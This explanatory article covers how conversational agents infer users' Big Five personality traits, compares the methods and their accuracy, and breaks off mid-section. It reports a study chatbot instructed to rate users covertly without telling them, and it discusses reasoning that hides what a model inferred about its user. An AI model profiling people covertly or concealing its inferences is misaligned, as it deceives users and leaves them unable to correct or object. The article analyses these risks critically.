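# Automatic personality inference by conversational agents: benefits, risks and how to judge them

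## What personality inference is and what has to be decided

Personality inference means using a computer to estimate a person's traits from their behaviour, such as the words they use, instead of from a questionnaire. Conversational agents, meaning software or robots that people talk or write to in ordinary language, can do this during almost any exchange. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can interpret and write language. An LLM can both answer a person's complaint and describe the person based on it.

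Suppose a customer writes to a phone maker's chatbot that a two-month-old phone keeps switching off at 40% charge. The customer has noted the time of each failure, has restarted the phone twice as the manual advises, and is afraid of losing photographs that aren't backed up. The chatbot needs these details because the charge level points to the battery and the photographs have to be backed up before any reset. But the company that runs the chatbot, called the operator, can also pass the same message to an LLM with a different instruction. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) includes an instruction that tells the model to summarise the emotional tone of a response, pick out cues to personality, justify its judgement in two or three sentences and score each of five traits from 1.0 to 5.0. The record of failures might raise this customer's score for conscientiousness,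 and the fear of losing the photographs might raise the score for neuroticism, but the customer would see only the repair advice.

Whoever runs such an agent has to decide whether to infer those five numbers from the conversation and, if so, what to do with them. Buyers, regulators and users may have to judge those decisions.

### The Big Five and how a questionnaire measures them

The five traits are the Big Five, the standard description of personality in psychology. Researchers arrived at them by having people rate long lists of adjectives and looking for words whose ratings were correlated. They assumed that ordinary language already has words for the differences that matter. Each trait is a continuous scale, so "introvert" and "extravert" are directions on a scale, with no border between them. The statements below come from the Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2), a questionnaire that Soto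 and John presented in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* in 2017.

| Trait | An everyday sign | Agreement raises the score | Agreement lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Reads up on a subject for its own sake | "Is curious about many different things" | "Has few artistic interests" |
| Conscientiousness | Keeps receipts and meets deadlines | "Keeps things neat and tidy" | "Tends to be lazy" |
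| Extraversion | Starts conversations with strangers | "Is talkative" | "Tends to be quiet" |
| Agreeableness | Supposes that a late friend had a good reason | "Assumes the best about people" | "Starts arguments with others" |
| Neuroticism | Lies awake over tomorrow's meeting | "Worries a lot" | "Is relaxed, handles stress well" |

Psychologists also call low neuroticism "emotional stability." Soto and John prefer "negative emotionality" to "neuroticism" because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis in everyday speech. The term would pose the same problem for an agent that shows users their scores.

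The BFI-2 has 60 statements, twelve for each trait, and people answer each on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Agreement counts towards the trait for six of the twelve statements and against it for the other six, so the scorer subtracts the answers to those six from 6, which turns a 1 into a 5. The trait score is the average of the twelve resulting numbers. Someone who gives "Is talkative" a 5 and "Tends to be quiet" a 1 therefore has two 5s counted in their extraversion average. The reversal keeps people who agree with everything from scoring high on every trait. A person who answers 4 throughout ends up with six 4s and six 2s for each trait, which average 3, the middle of the scale.

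Self-report, a person's own answers to such a questionnaire, is the usual but fallible standard for judging inferred scores. Štajner and Yenikent (2020), in *A Survey of Automatic Personality Detection from Texts*, point out that people answer in ways that make them look good. People also compare themselves with those around them, so an introvert whose friends are even quieter may report being an extravert.

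### What a correlation means

Researchers test an inference program by calculating the correlation, written r, between its scores and the same people's self-reports, which measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. An r of 1 means a perfect linear relation, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means that one score tends to fall as the other rises.

Völkel, Schödel and colleagues, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Utilizing Personality Traits for Personalization in HCI*, cite an average correlation of r = .34 for predictions from digital footprints, the traces people leave on social media and phones. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, then for two people picked at random, the one with the higher inferred score also has the higher self-report about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Völkel and colleagues accept such scores as a best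 guess that may be useful for adjustments across large groups, but consider them too imprecise to tell which of two individuals scores higher.

Questionnaires do not produce perfect correlations either. When Soto and John gave the BFI-2 to 110 students twice, eight weeks apart, the scores correlated at .76 to .84, depending on the trait. Students' self-reports correlated at .56 on average with ratings by someone who knew them well, usually a friend or partner. A program that reached .56 would agree with people's self-reports about as closely as their friends and partners do.

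A correlation also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. If a program scored everybody one point too low, r would not change, because the order of people and the distances between them would stay the same. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people held 20 short guided conversations with an LLM and then filled in a 50-item questionnaire. Correlations between the LLM and questionnaire scores ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. Yet extraversion was one of two traits on which the average LLM and questionnaire scores differed significantly. With so few people, the .58 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .3 to .8.

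### From word counts to LLMs

Attempts to infer personality from text began with counting words. In 1999 the psychologists Pennebaker and King used a word-counting program to show that people differ in linguistic style and that the differences persist across time and context. Argamon and colleagues made the first attempt at automatic detection in 2005, sorting essay writers into two groups on extraversion and on neuroticism. Štajner and Yenikent report that they were right 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (Celli, Kartelj and colleagues, 2026) dates the field from 2005. Researchers then moved to Facebook and Twitter, which offered far more data but, in Štajner and Yenikent's judgement, not much better results. In 2018 the Cambridge Analytica scandal made the practice notorious. With LLMs, nobody has to gather data and train a separate model for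 each trait. An LLM can also hold the conversation from which it infers personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had GPT-4 chat with 566 people and then score the transcripts.

### Inference, agent personality and adaptation

In personality inference, an agent estimates the personality of its user. Vinciarelli and Mohammadi (2014) call this automatic personality recognition, and they call giving the agent a personality of its own automatic personality synthesis. An agent can have a personality without estimating the user's. For example, a designer can give a chatbot a cheerful, talkative manner that is the same for every customer. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) is also an example of synthesis, because it codes Big Five traits into the way a chatbot recovers from errors.

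Personality adaptation means changing what an agent says, or how it says it, to suit the user's personality. This requires some information about that personality, which can come from a questionnaire the user knowingly fills in rather than from inference. Inference can also happen without adaptation, as when a researcher only wants the scores.

People often confuse these questions and so misread the evidence. If users prefer a warm robot to a neutral one, that supports building warm robots but not profiling users. If an agent adapts successfully to questionnaire scores, adaptation may be worth having, but inferred scores may not be good enough to guide it. Even a perfect score does not settle what the agent should do. Völkel and colleagues report some findings that favour personality matching, in which the agent displays the same traits as the user, and others that people are drawn to an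 agent that complements them.

### Traits, moods and stated facts

*On Text-based Personality Computing* (2022) uses the American Psychological Association's dictionary definition of traits as "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristics" that one infers from a pattern of behaviour and feeling. A mood is temporary, so a customer who writes in capitals after a day without a phone may be calm for the rest of the year. A support line is a poor place to find out, because people mostly contact it when something has broken.

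Facts that users state are a separate category. If a customer mentions working nights, the agent can decide to ring in the afternoon without inferring anything about the customer's character. The categories become harder to tell apart once a system writes things down. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT's memory, the notes about a user that the agent keeps and uses in later conversations. One example is an entry recording that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over major career decisions. That wording describes a lasting characteristic, even if the user had only reported one bad week.

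The distinction matters for the operator's decision because much of what people want from a personality profile needs only a mood or a fact. To reassure a frightened customer, for example, an agent needs to notice the fear in their current message. Štajner and Yenikent observed in 2020 that conversational agents had mostly adapted to users' emotions and not to their deeper traits, probably because trait detection worked badly on short utterances.

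### From the user's words to an effect on the user

Between the customer's message and any benefit or harm from personality adaptation lie five links.

1. The agent collects words. The customer gets help with the phone, and the operator gets a transcript that it can use again. This link fails when the words carry little information about personality. Peters and colleagues found a mean correlation of .443 with self-report when their chatbot steered the talk towards personality, and only .117 when it behaved as an ordinary assistant.
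2. A model infers traits from the words. The operator obtains a description without putting 60 questions to anyone, and the customer saves the time. The scores may still be wrong for this customer, even if they are fairly good on average.
3. The operator keeps or uses the profile, that is, the trait scores or statements about the user. The customer may gain continuity from one conversation to the next. Third parties can gain too: the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection advisers of the time, describe a data broker that sorts people into segments and sells the result to companies for targeting. A profile that has gone out of date, or that never reaches the agent, does the customer no good.
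4. The agent changes its behaviour. It might send the careful customer a numbered checklist and give the anxious one a word about the photographs first. The operator hopes for loyalty or sales, and an advertiser might pay to have an offer worded to suit. Sometimes nothing useful changes, or two traits call for opposite replies.
5. The change affects the user, who trusts the agent more, buys a repair plan or feels watched. If the user would have reacted in the same way to the standard reply, the profile has achieved nothing.

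A claim that adaptation helps or manipulates people is true only if all five links hold. If each link held independently in four cases out of five, all five would hold in about one case in three. A good result at the end does not prove that the middle links held. Customers may like the checklist because checklists are useful to everyone, and sending it to people whose profiles do not call for it would test this.

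A stored personality profile can reduce a user's privacy even if the agent never uses it to adapt its replies. The profile can leak, or a broker can sell it, and it can do damage whether it is true or false.

### What makes profiling covert

Covert profiling means inferring people's traits without telling them that this is happening or what it is for. Peters and colleagues instructed one version of their chatbot to rate users on the Big Five and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". Participants had consented to take part in research and knew that they were talking to an AI, but nobody had told them the study's purpose. They rated this version as no less natural or pleasant than one that simply tried to get to know them. Users apparently cannot tell from how a conversation feels whether they are being profiled. Matšenas and colleagues, by contrast, gave participants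 a written statement of their study's purpose beforehand and showed them their own scores at the end.

Profiling can also be covert when someone applies it to text that people wrote earlier for another purpose. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) derives personality-style profiles from two released, anonymised collections of chatbot conversations. It acknowledges that users did not provide those conversations for psychological assessment, and it cautions against treating the profiles as reliable for any individual.

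The Article 29 Working Party calls profiling "often invisible to the data subject", since it creates new data that the person never supplied. If the phone maker notified customers only that it "uses conversations to improve its service", they would not know that a score for neuroticism exists, and so could not correct the score or object to it.

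## Choosing how to infer personality from conversation

An operator can turn a customer's messages into trait scores in four ways. It can count certain kinds of words and apply a formula, train a classifier, ask an LLM for the scores, or ask an LLM to fill in a personality questionnaire as the customer would. Formulas and classifiers require text from many people whose questionnaire scores the operator already has, while an LLM needs only the customer's text and an instruction.

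To see how the methods differ, suppose that the customer with the failing phone writes these 50 words:

> My phone keeps switching off at 40%. I wrote down the time of each failure and restarted the phone twice, as the manual says. I'm worried I'll lose my photos, and I'm nervous about trying a reset. My sister says I should relax, but I can't until I know the photos are safe.

Every score and weight that the examples below derive from this message is illustrative. No program produced them.

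### Counting words

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which Pennebaker and King used in 1999, compares each word of a text with lists of words for categories such as anger, family or work, then calculates what percentage of the text's words are in each category. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0% for positive emotion. The current version has more than 100 lists, and a word can be on several of them.

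Researchers convert these percentages into trait scores with a regression, a formula that multiplies each percentage by a weight and adds up the results. They collect texts and questionnaire scores from many people, and a computer finds the weights that bring the formula's results closest to the questionnaire scores. They then test the formula on people whose texts weren't used to set the weights.

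In the customer's message, ten of the 50 words are first-person singular ("I", "my", "I'm", "I'll"), which makes 20%. "Worried" and "nervous" make 4% for anxiety, and "can't" makes 2% for negation. An illustrative formula for neuroticism might start at 2.4 and add 0.03 for each percentage point of first-person words, 0.10 for anxiety and 0.05 for negation:

2.4 + (0.03 × 20) + (0.10 × 4) + (0.05 × 2) = 3.5

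The weights are invented, but their direction is based on a study by Mairesse, Walker and colleagues (2007), *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality*. In that study, less emotionally stable students used more words from all three categories in their essays. The correlations with emotional stability were −.15 for first-person words, −.14 for anxiety words and −.12 for negations. A correlation of .15 accounts for only about 2% of the differences between people, so a formula has to combine many such cues.

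Mairesse and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to infer personality from dialogue. They used 2,479 essays, as well as recordings of random snippets from the daily conversations of 96 people, about 1,000 words per person. For the essays, they calculated 88 LIWC categories and 14 other properties of the words, such as how concrete they are and how early children learn them. For the conversations, they added features of the speaker's voice and the share of questions, commands, assertions and short prompts like "yeah", for a total of 117 features. A regression with more features than people can fit the original group perfectly by chance, so testing it on new people is essential.

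Their comparison also shows why a formula built on essays may fail in a chat. Using more words was an important sign of extraversion in conversation but not in essays. Results also depend on how personality is measured. Eighteen observers who listened to the recordings rated speakers who used more anger words as more extraverted (r = .37), but anger words had almost no correlation with the speakers' own questionnaire scores for extraversion (r = −.02). Models trained on observers' ratings did better than models trained on self-reports, so an operator has to decide whether it wants to know how customers see themselves or how they appear to others.

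The main advantage of word counting is that anyone can check it. The operator can trace the customer's 3.5 to thirteen words and three weights. But the count ignores context, so "I'm not worried" adds to the anxiety percentage just as "I'm worried" does, and Štajner and Yenikent note that word counts miss irony. Word counts are also less reliable for short texts. LIWC's developers advise scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words, which covers many support messages. Replacing one neutral word with an anxious one would raise the neuroticism score by 0.2 in the customer's message, but by only 0.01 in a text of 1,000 words.

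### Training a classifier

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups, such as high and low extraversion. Similar programs predict a score on the full scale. Developers recruit people who answer a personality questionnaire and supply text, train the program to predict the questionnaire results from the text, and then test it on people whose data was not used in training.

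The program can find useful words that no psychologist put on a list. According to Mairesse and colleagues, Oberlander and Gill found that extraverts tended to write "Hi" and "Take care" in emails, while introverts preferred "Hello". More recent classifiers start from a language model trained on general text, which developers then fine-tune, or train further, on the personality data. Such a model takes account of word order, so it can treat "not nervous" differently from "nervous". Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke built one such model, InterviewBERT, to predict six traits from job interviews. Matšenas and colleagues report that it used more than three million transcripts and reached an average correlation of .37.

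Getting the labelled data is the hard part. A Facebook application called MyPersonality collected it by offering users a personality test with immediate feedback and inviting them to donate their status updates to research. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) uses data from users who answered all 100 questions of that test. The phone maker would have to persuade many customers to fill in a questionnaire and let it link their answers to their chats.

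It could avoid this by buying a classifier that someone else trained, but that classifier might not suit its customers' messages. *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* (2023) gave ChatGPT personality labels from a fine-tuned RoBERTa model as extra information for other tasks. The labels helped ChatGPT judge whether a text was positive or negative but made it worse at detecting stress in web posts. According to the paper, stress detection got worse because what RoBERTa had learned from one collection of posts did not carry over to another.

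A classifier makes most sense for an operator that handles many similar conversations and can collect questionnaires from the same population. Once trained, it is cheap to run, always gives the same text the same score, and can run on the operator's own computers.

### Asking an LLM for the scores

An operator with no labelled data can give an LLM the customer's text and a very short instruction to score it on the Big Five personality traits. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* used a prompt that began "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions", supplied each person's last 200 status updates and repeated the request three times to make the scores more reliable.

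Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) wrote a longer instruction in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*. They told the LLM to act as an expert psychologist and listed components of each trait, such as order, dutifulness and self-discipline for conscientiousness. They then asked it to score every trait from 1 to 5, to the nearest tenth, with no explanation.

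From the customer's message, an LLM might, for example, rate the customer 4.2 on conscientiousness, 3.0 on agreeableness, 3.9 on neuroticism, 3.0 on openness and 2.8 on extraversion. The message contains almost no evidence about openness, but the instruction requires a score anyway. A better instruction would let the LLM answer that there is not enough evidence.

Unlike a word count, the LLM can interpret the sister's remark and the "can't" that follows it. But it provides no formula to check. If the operator asks for reasons, the LLM will write some, but they may not describe how it produced the score. The scores can also change when the LLM's provider updates the model.

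Agreement between LLMs is weak evidence that their personality labels are correct, because LLMs that have learned from similar text may share the same stereotypes. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) used DeepSeek-v4-flash to label users low, medium or high on each trait from their profile information. GPT-5.4 gave the same label 84% of the time and never the opposite one.

### Asking an LLM to answer the questionnaire

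The operator can ask the LLM how far the customer would agree with each statement in a questionnaire, such as "Gets nervous easily", instead of asking for a neuroticism score. The operator then calculates the trait scores from the answers with simple arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues used the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two statements for each trait, one of them reverse-scored. The table shows illustrative answers for two traits.

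| Trait | Statement | LLM's answer for the customer | Value that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | "Gets nervous easily" | 4 | 4 |
| Neuroticism | "Is relaxed, handles stress well" (reverse-scored) | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Conscientiousness | "Does a thorough job" | 4 | 4 |
| Conscientiousness | "Tends to be lazy" (reverse-scored) | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The customer scores 4.0 for neuroticism and 4.5 for conscientiousness. If the operator's software did not reverse the answers, the conscientiousness score would be 2.5, and a careful customer would look slightly careless.

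Zhu and colleagues compared this route with direct scoring, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The 102 participants, 96 of them men, had filled in the BFI-10 and answered five interview questions, speaking for up to three minutes on each. The questions covered the previous day, a recent challenge, how they coped with it, an unpleasant event and a good one.

The paper concludes that going through the items makes the scores more accurate. It bases this mainly on the mean difference, the gap between the average inferred score and the average self-report. For GPT-4o the gap shrank on four of the five traits, most clearly on openness, where it fell from 0.38 to 0.09. For GPT-4o mini it shrank on three. The paper also counts GPT-4o's extraversion scores as improved, although the gap for that trait grew from 0.51 to 0.60.

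A small mean difference does not show that a method can tell one person from another. A program that gave every customer the average self-report score would have a mean difference of zero, but its scores would be useless for adapting to anybody. The correlations are more relevant, and they were close to zero, ranging from −.06 to .18 for GPT-4o's direct trait scores and from −.11 to .26 for its answers to single items.

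Two details of the procedure may have made matters worse. Zhu and colleagues removed common function words from the transcripts before scoring. Standard lists of these words include "I" and "not", so "I'm not nervous" may have reached the LLM as "nervous". For the items, they also told the LLM to give high scores to responses that align with "the trait's facets". That suits "Does a thorough job", but for "Tends to be lazy" it could lead the LLM to give a diligent person a high score. An operator that copies the method should leave the text intact and ask about agreement with each statement.

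*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, a later paper by the same three researchers, tested item-by-item scoring on 518 people with three other LLMs. The best correlation for any item was .27. LLMs do better with stronger evidence, such as questionnaire answers. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), LLMs received people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire and predicted the same people's answers to other questionnaires. The predictions closely reproduced how the scales correlate in human data. LLMs can evidently work out how one questionnaire answer relates to another, but a support chat contains no questionnaire answers.

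Item-by-item scoring is still the better choice for an operator with no labelled data, because its output is easier to inspect. A reviewer can see that the customer's neuroticism score is based partly on a 2 for "Is relaxed, handles stress well", and a customer can dispute that answer more easily than a bare score of 4.0. The evidence does not show that the method is better at telling customers apart.

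### Ordinary chats or steered ones

These methods can only use what the customer happens to talk about. The operator can accept that and score ordinary chats, or have the agent steer the conversation towards subjects that reveal more about personality.

Peters and colleagues varied both the chatbot's behavior and the participants' instructions. Over 15 messages per user, the chatbot acted as an ordinary assistant, got to know the user or secretly rated the user's traits. Steering the conversation made the personality scores much more accurate. Telling participants to talk as they would with a new acquaintance, rather than use the chatbot however they liked, made no significant difference. The chatbot's questions therefore seem to matter more than the user's intentions.

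Matšenas and colleagues wrote 20 questions for this purpose, four per trait. For conscientiousness, their LLM asked about one important thing the person had to get done that week and how it went. For neuroticism, it asked about a recent mistake. The researchers preferred questions about actual behaviour to hypothetical ones, and specific questions to general ones, such as how someone spends Saturday morning rather than how they like to spend their free time. The LLM could follow up on each question until it had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. A separate LLM then scored all 20 conversations together.

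Ordinary chats take no extra time from the customer, and the operator already has them. Steering the conversation takes time and draws out personal details that the operator does not need for the repair. A question about a recent mistake would also seem odd to someone with a broken phone. An operator willing to spend a customer's time on such questions should consider offering the BFI-10 instead. Rating its ten statements takes less effort than writing 15 messages, the answers are self-reports rather than estimates of them, and the customer knows what the questions are for.

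### Voice, timing and other signals

A voice assistant or robot can also infer personality from how people speak. Mairesse and colleagues measured pitch, loudness and speaking rate. People rated as extraverted, whether by themselves or by observers, spoke more loudly and varied their loudness more. People who described themselves as neurotic tended to speak quietly and evenly, a cue that the observers did not use. Such cues do not transfer reliably between cultures. Earlier research that Mairesse and colleagues review found that American extraverts pause less than introverts, while German extraverts pause more. A microphone may also pick up other people in the room.

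*PersonaTAB* (2025) combines words, sound and conversational behaviour in spoken dialogues where both sides can talk at once, as on the telephone. Other systems go beyond conversation. *LogToPersona* (2026) uses an LLM to describe a phone's owner from a log of when they sleep, which apps they open, what they type, whom they call and how far they are from home. A phone maker might be able to collect all of this, but most of it is irrelevant to a battery fault, and it would reveal much more about the customer than the chat does.

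### Adjustments that leave no score

All four methods produce an explicit score, which an operator can store, a tester can compare with questionnaire results and a customer can ask to see. An LLM may also adjust to a user without anyone requesting a score. The customer's worried message changes the LLM's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next words, and this alone might lead to a gentler reply. Researchers call the information about a user in these activations an implicit user model.

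Researchers train probes, small classifiers that predict a user's attributes from a language model's activations. In a talk, Viegas (2024) gave the example of a probe that classed a user as wealthy after the user wrote "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" Viegas asked whether the probe had detected something about the user or only about the words.

In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes on the LLM Llama-2-Chat-13B that identified users' age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple program with no LLM reached 92% to 98% using only the words and letter sequences. The probes' accuracy therefore cannot establish that the LLM has a model of its user, although it may have one.

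Better evidence comes from changing the activations and observing whether the output changes. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs real conversations and asked multiple-choice questions about each user, such as the user's likely income. They then trained an add-on that compresses the activations into 128 numbers and inserts these into a second copy of the LLM, so that the copy would give the same answers as the original without receiving the conversation. Editing these numbers switched Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a chosen alternative 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. In one example, lowering the inferred income made the LLM recommend cheaper travel.

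The edits were imprecise, since answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. The 13 attributes included education, emotional state and trust in AI but none of the Big Five, so the experiment does not show that LLMs represent those traits. It also measured the LLM's inferences about users, which may be false.

An operator that wants to know whether its agent adjusts in this way should test it with realistic conversations. Many researchers instead plant cues, such as a sentence in which the user states their gender. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used introductions with and without such statements, and its probes reached 100% accuracy. Probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on planted cues scored .99 out of 1 on similar examples but only .43 on what Llama-3.1-8B inferred from natural conversations.

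Asking the LLM what it has inferred is not enough either. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), probes identified LLMs' impressions of a writer's warmth and competence more accurately than direct questions did. An LLM's written reasoning may not mention the user either. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names and email addresses of different people. When these belonged to well-known figures in AI, Claude reported slightly less confidence that it would act as it had just said. Its reasoning explicitly referred to recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials, though the effect concerned identity rather than personality.

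The remaining option is to study the agent's behaviour. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses an agent's choices to infer what information it holds about its user, without assuming how that information is stored. The phone maker could similarly send the same repair question many times, after either an anxious or a calm opening message, and compare the replies. If the replies differ consistently between the two, the agent is adapting to its users even though the company has never calculated a trait score. A notice saying that the company does not score customers' personalities would be true, but customers could wrongly conclude that everyone gets the same answer.

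## Checking how accurate the inferred profile is

An operator can test explicit trait scores before relying on them, which is an advantage over adjustments that leave no score. The phone maker could compare the scores with customers' questionnaire answers, score the same text several times, and repeat the comparison on real support chats. It could also look for groups of customers whom the method misjudges and check whether the scores predict anything customers do later. A method can pass one of these checks and fail another, so a single accuracy figure from a supplier is not enough.

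### What a correlation means for one customer

Studies usually report agreement with self-report as a correlation, which does not show how often an agent would misjudge someone. Suppose that the phone maker adds a reassuring sentence for every customer whose inferred neuroticism is above the median, the score that divides its customers into two equal halves. Suppose also that inferred and self-reported scores are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and that the relation between them is linear. The probability that a customer placed above the median also reports an above-median score is then:

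1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The arcsine is in radians. Two jointly normal scores with correlation r behave like the positions of one random point along two axes that cross at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the crossing. In a share θ/π of those directions, its position is positive along one axis and negative along the other, so one score is above its median and the other is below. The scores therefore disagree half the time at r = 0, where the axes are at right angles, and never at r = 1, where the axes coincide. The probability of agreement is 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals the expression above.

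At r = .12 the result is about 54%, and at r = .44 it is about 65%. If the phone maker reassured 1,000 customers, around 460 would have below-median self-reports in the first case and around 355 in the second, compared with about 500 if it chose customers at random. Even the correlation of .56 that Soto and John found between students and people who knew them well corresponds to only 69%.

The agent is right more often if it acts only on extreme scores. Among the tenth of customers with the highest inferred neuroticism, about 80% would report above-median neuroticism at r = .44, but only 58% at r = .12. The drawback is that the other nine-tenths get the standard reply.

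### GPT-4 in 2024

Peters and colleagues collected their data in February 2024 and measured accuracy against the full BFI-2. The mean correlation was .44 for the chatbot that secretly rated users, .22 for the one that only tried to get to know them, and .12 for the plain assistant.

The correlations behind these averages differed widely between traits. Among people who used the assessing chatbot however they liked, the correlation was .64 for neuroticism but .25 for agreeableness. Among those told to converse as with a new acquaintance, the correlations for these traits were .46 and .47. The plain assistant's conversations gave essentially no information about conscientiousness (−.00 and .06), the trait the phone maker would want to use to decide who gets a detailed checklist. Each combination of chatbot and instructions had only about 94 people, so individual correlations are uncertain.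 The .25 for agreeableness is compatible with true values from .05 to .42.

On a seven-point scale, users rated conversations with the chatbot that secretly assessed them 5.1 to 5.2 for naturalness, compared with 4.6 for the plain assistant. They also thought it asked much better questions. The plain assistant did better only on the quality of its answers, scoring 5.8 to 6.0 compared with 5.3 to 5.5. The assessing chatbot's lower answer quality is a real drawback for a support line, because people come for answers.

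Peters and colleagues considered their results a lower bound because they had used simple prompts, short conversations and participants who didn't really need the chatbot. But accuracy has not simply risen in later studies with newer LLMs.

### Why newer studies disagree

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues report the most favourable recent evidence in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026). They had seven commercial LLMs, with no training for the task, score text from recordings of whatever was on people's minds and from daily video diaries. The agreement between the LLMs' scores and self-reports matched or exceeded several established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them. Averaging the scores of all seven LLMs worked best.

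The University of Michigan press release *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. It also acknowledges that the study, which had just over 160 participants, did not test the LLMs against the judgements of friends or family. The claim therefore rests on comparing the LLMs' results with benchmarks. Even a perfect match with self-report would show only that an LLM had reproduced what people think of themselves.

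*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the least favourable evidence. It is the published version of *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, with GPT-5 mini added. When LLMs scored the 518 interviews directly, none had a correlation with self-report above .25 for any trait, and some correlations were negative. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, uses the same interviews and reports correlations between −.09 and .16 for GPT-5 mini without training. Their average across the five traits is no better than guessing.

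Both papers used a short questionnaire, the BFI-10, but its random error explains little of the failure. In this sample, people's answers to the two statements for each trait were not very consistent. The 2026 paper reports a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of that consistency with a maximum of 1, of .43 for openness and .69 for conscientiousness. Random error in a questionnaire limits how closely anything can correlate with it, and the limit is about the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, or roughly .83 for conscientiousness. GPT-5 mini's correlation of .16 was far below this limit.

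The way the text was prepared doesn't seem to be the main reason for the poor results either. The 2025 study stripped out punctuation and common function words, which may have removed some of the meaning. But the 2026 study gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions, and the results were still poor.

The kind of text is a better explanation, and Zhu and colleagues offer it in part. Their interviewers asked firefighters about frightening incidents and other participants about illness, injury or the first year of college. Much of what people say about a fire describes the event rather than their personality. Wright's participants talked about whatever was on their minds or described their days. A follow-up by Wright's group, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked people to describe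 the day's most significant event, including who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Entries averaged only 120 words, but a series of them shows the same person in many situations, whereas an interview captures a single occasion.

Averaging several LLMs probably helped too. It cancels out errors that differ between LLMs, but not errors they all share.

### What training adds

The 2026 interview study also shows how much difference training can make. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews and questionnaire scores of 80% of the participants, then tested it on the remaining 20%, about 104 people. They trained it twice with the same settings, and the correlations were .69 and .72 for conscientiousness, .63 in both runs for agreeableness, and .42 and .40 for neuroticism. Extraversion fell from .39 in one run to .17 in the other, and openness was slightly negative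 in both. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that agreement with self-report rose with the degree of customisation in a large sample of written responses, and that LLMs without training did worst.

The table gives the mean correlation across the five traits for studies that report all five. It also gives the share of people who would be placed on the correct side of the median, calculated with the formula above.

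| Text | Scoring | Study | Mean r | Correct side of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 messages to a plain assistant | GPT-4, no training | Peters and colleagues | .12 | 54% |
| 15 messages to a chatbot getting to know the user | GPT-4, no training | Peters and colleagues | .22 | 57% |
| 15 messages to a chatbot secretly rating the user | GPT-4, no training | Peters and colleagues | .44 | 65% |
| 20 guided conversations | LLM, no training | Matšenas and colleagues | .46 | 65% |
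| Interviews, often about stressful events | GPT-5 mini, no training | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | .01 | 50% |
| The same interviews | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned twice | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | .41 and .36 | 63% and 62% |

The .72 correlation for conscientiousness may be inflated. It is well above Soto and John's .56 and not far below the questionnaire's limit of .83. The 518 participants came from five earlier studies, each with its own interview questions. A fine-tuned LLM could learn to recognise a firefighter's interview from its questions and give every firefighter the average firefighter's score. If the five groups differ in average conscientiousness, this alone would produce a positive correlation, even if the LLM could not tell which firefighters were more conscientious.

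Another result fits this explanation. A simpler model, which calculated scores from a numerical summary of each interview, reached .58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people, but .48 after training on all 414. A model should need many more examples to learn subtle signs of individual character than to tell firefighters from students. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the drop came from a setting they did not tune, and they may be right. Calculating the correlation separately within each of the five groups would help settle the question. An operator whose customers include both businesses and students should ask any supplier for the same calculation.

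### Accuracy on real chats

A method's accuracy on interviews or diaries can't predict how well it will work on support messages. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* provides the closest evidence to everyday chatbot use. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people and fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers to sort users into three groups on each trait. The classifiers beat chance in multiple cases, but not all. For extraversion, accuracy improved by 44% over the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection.

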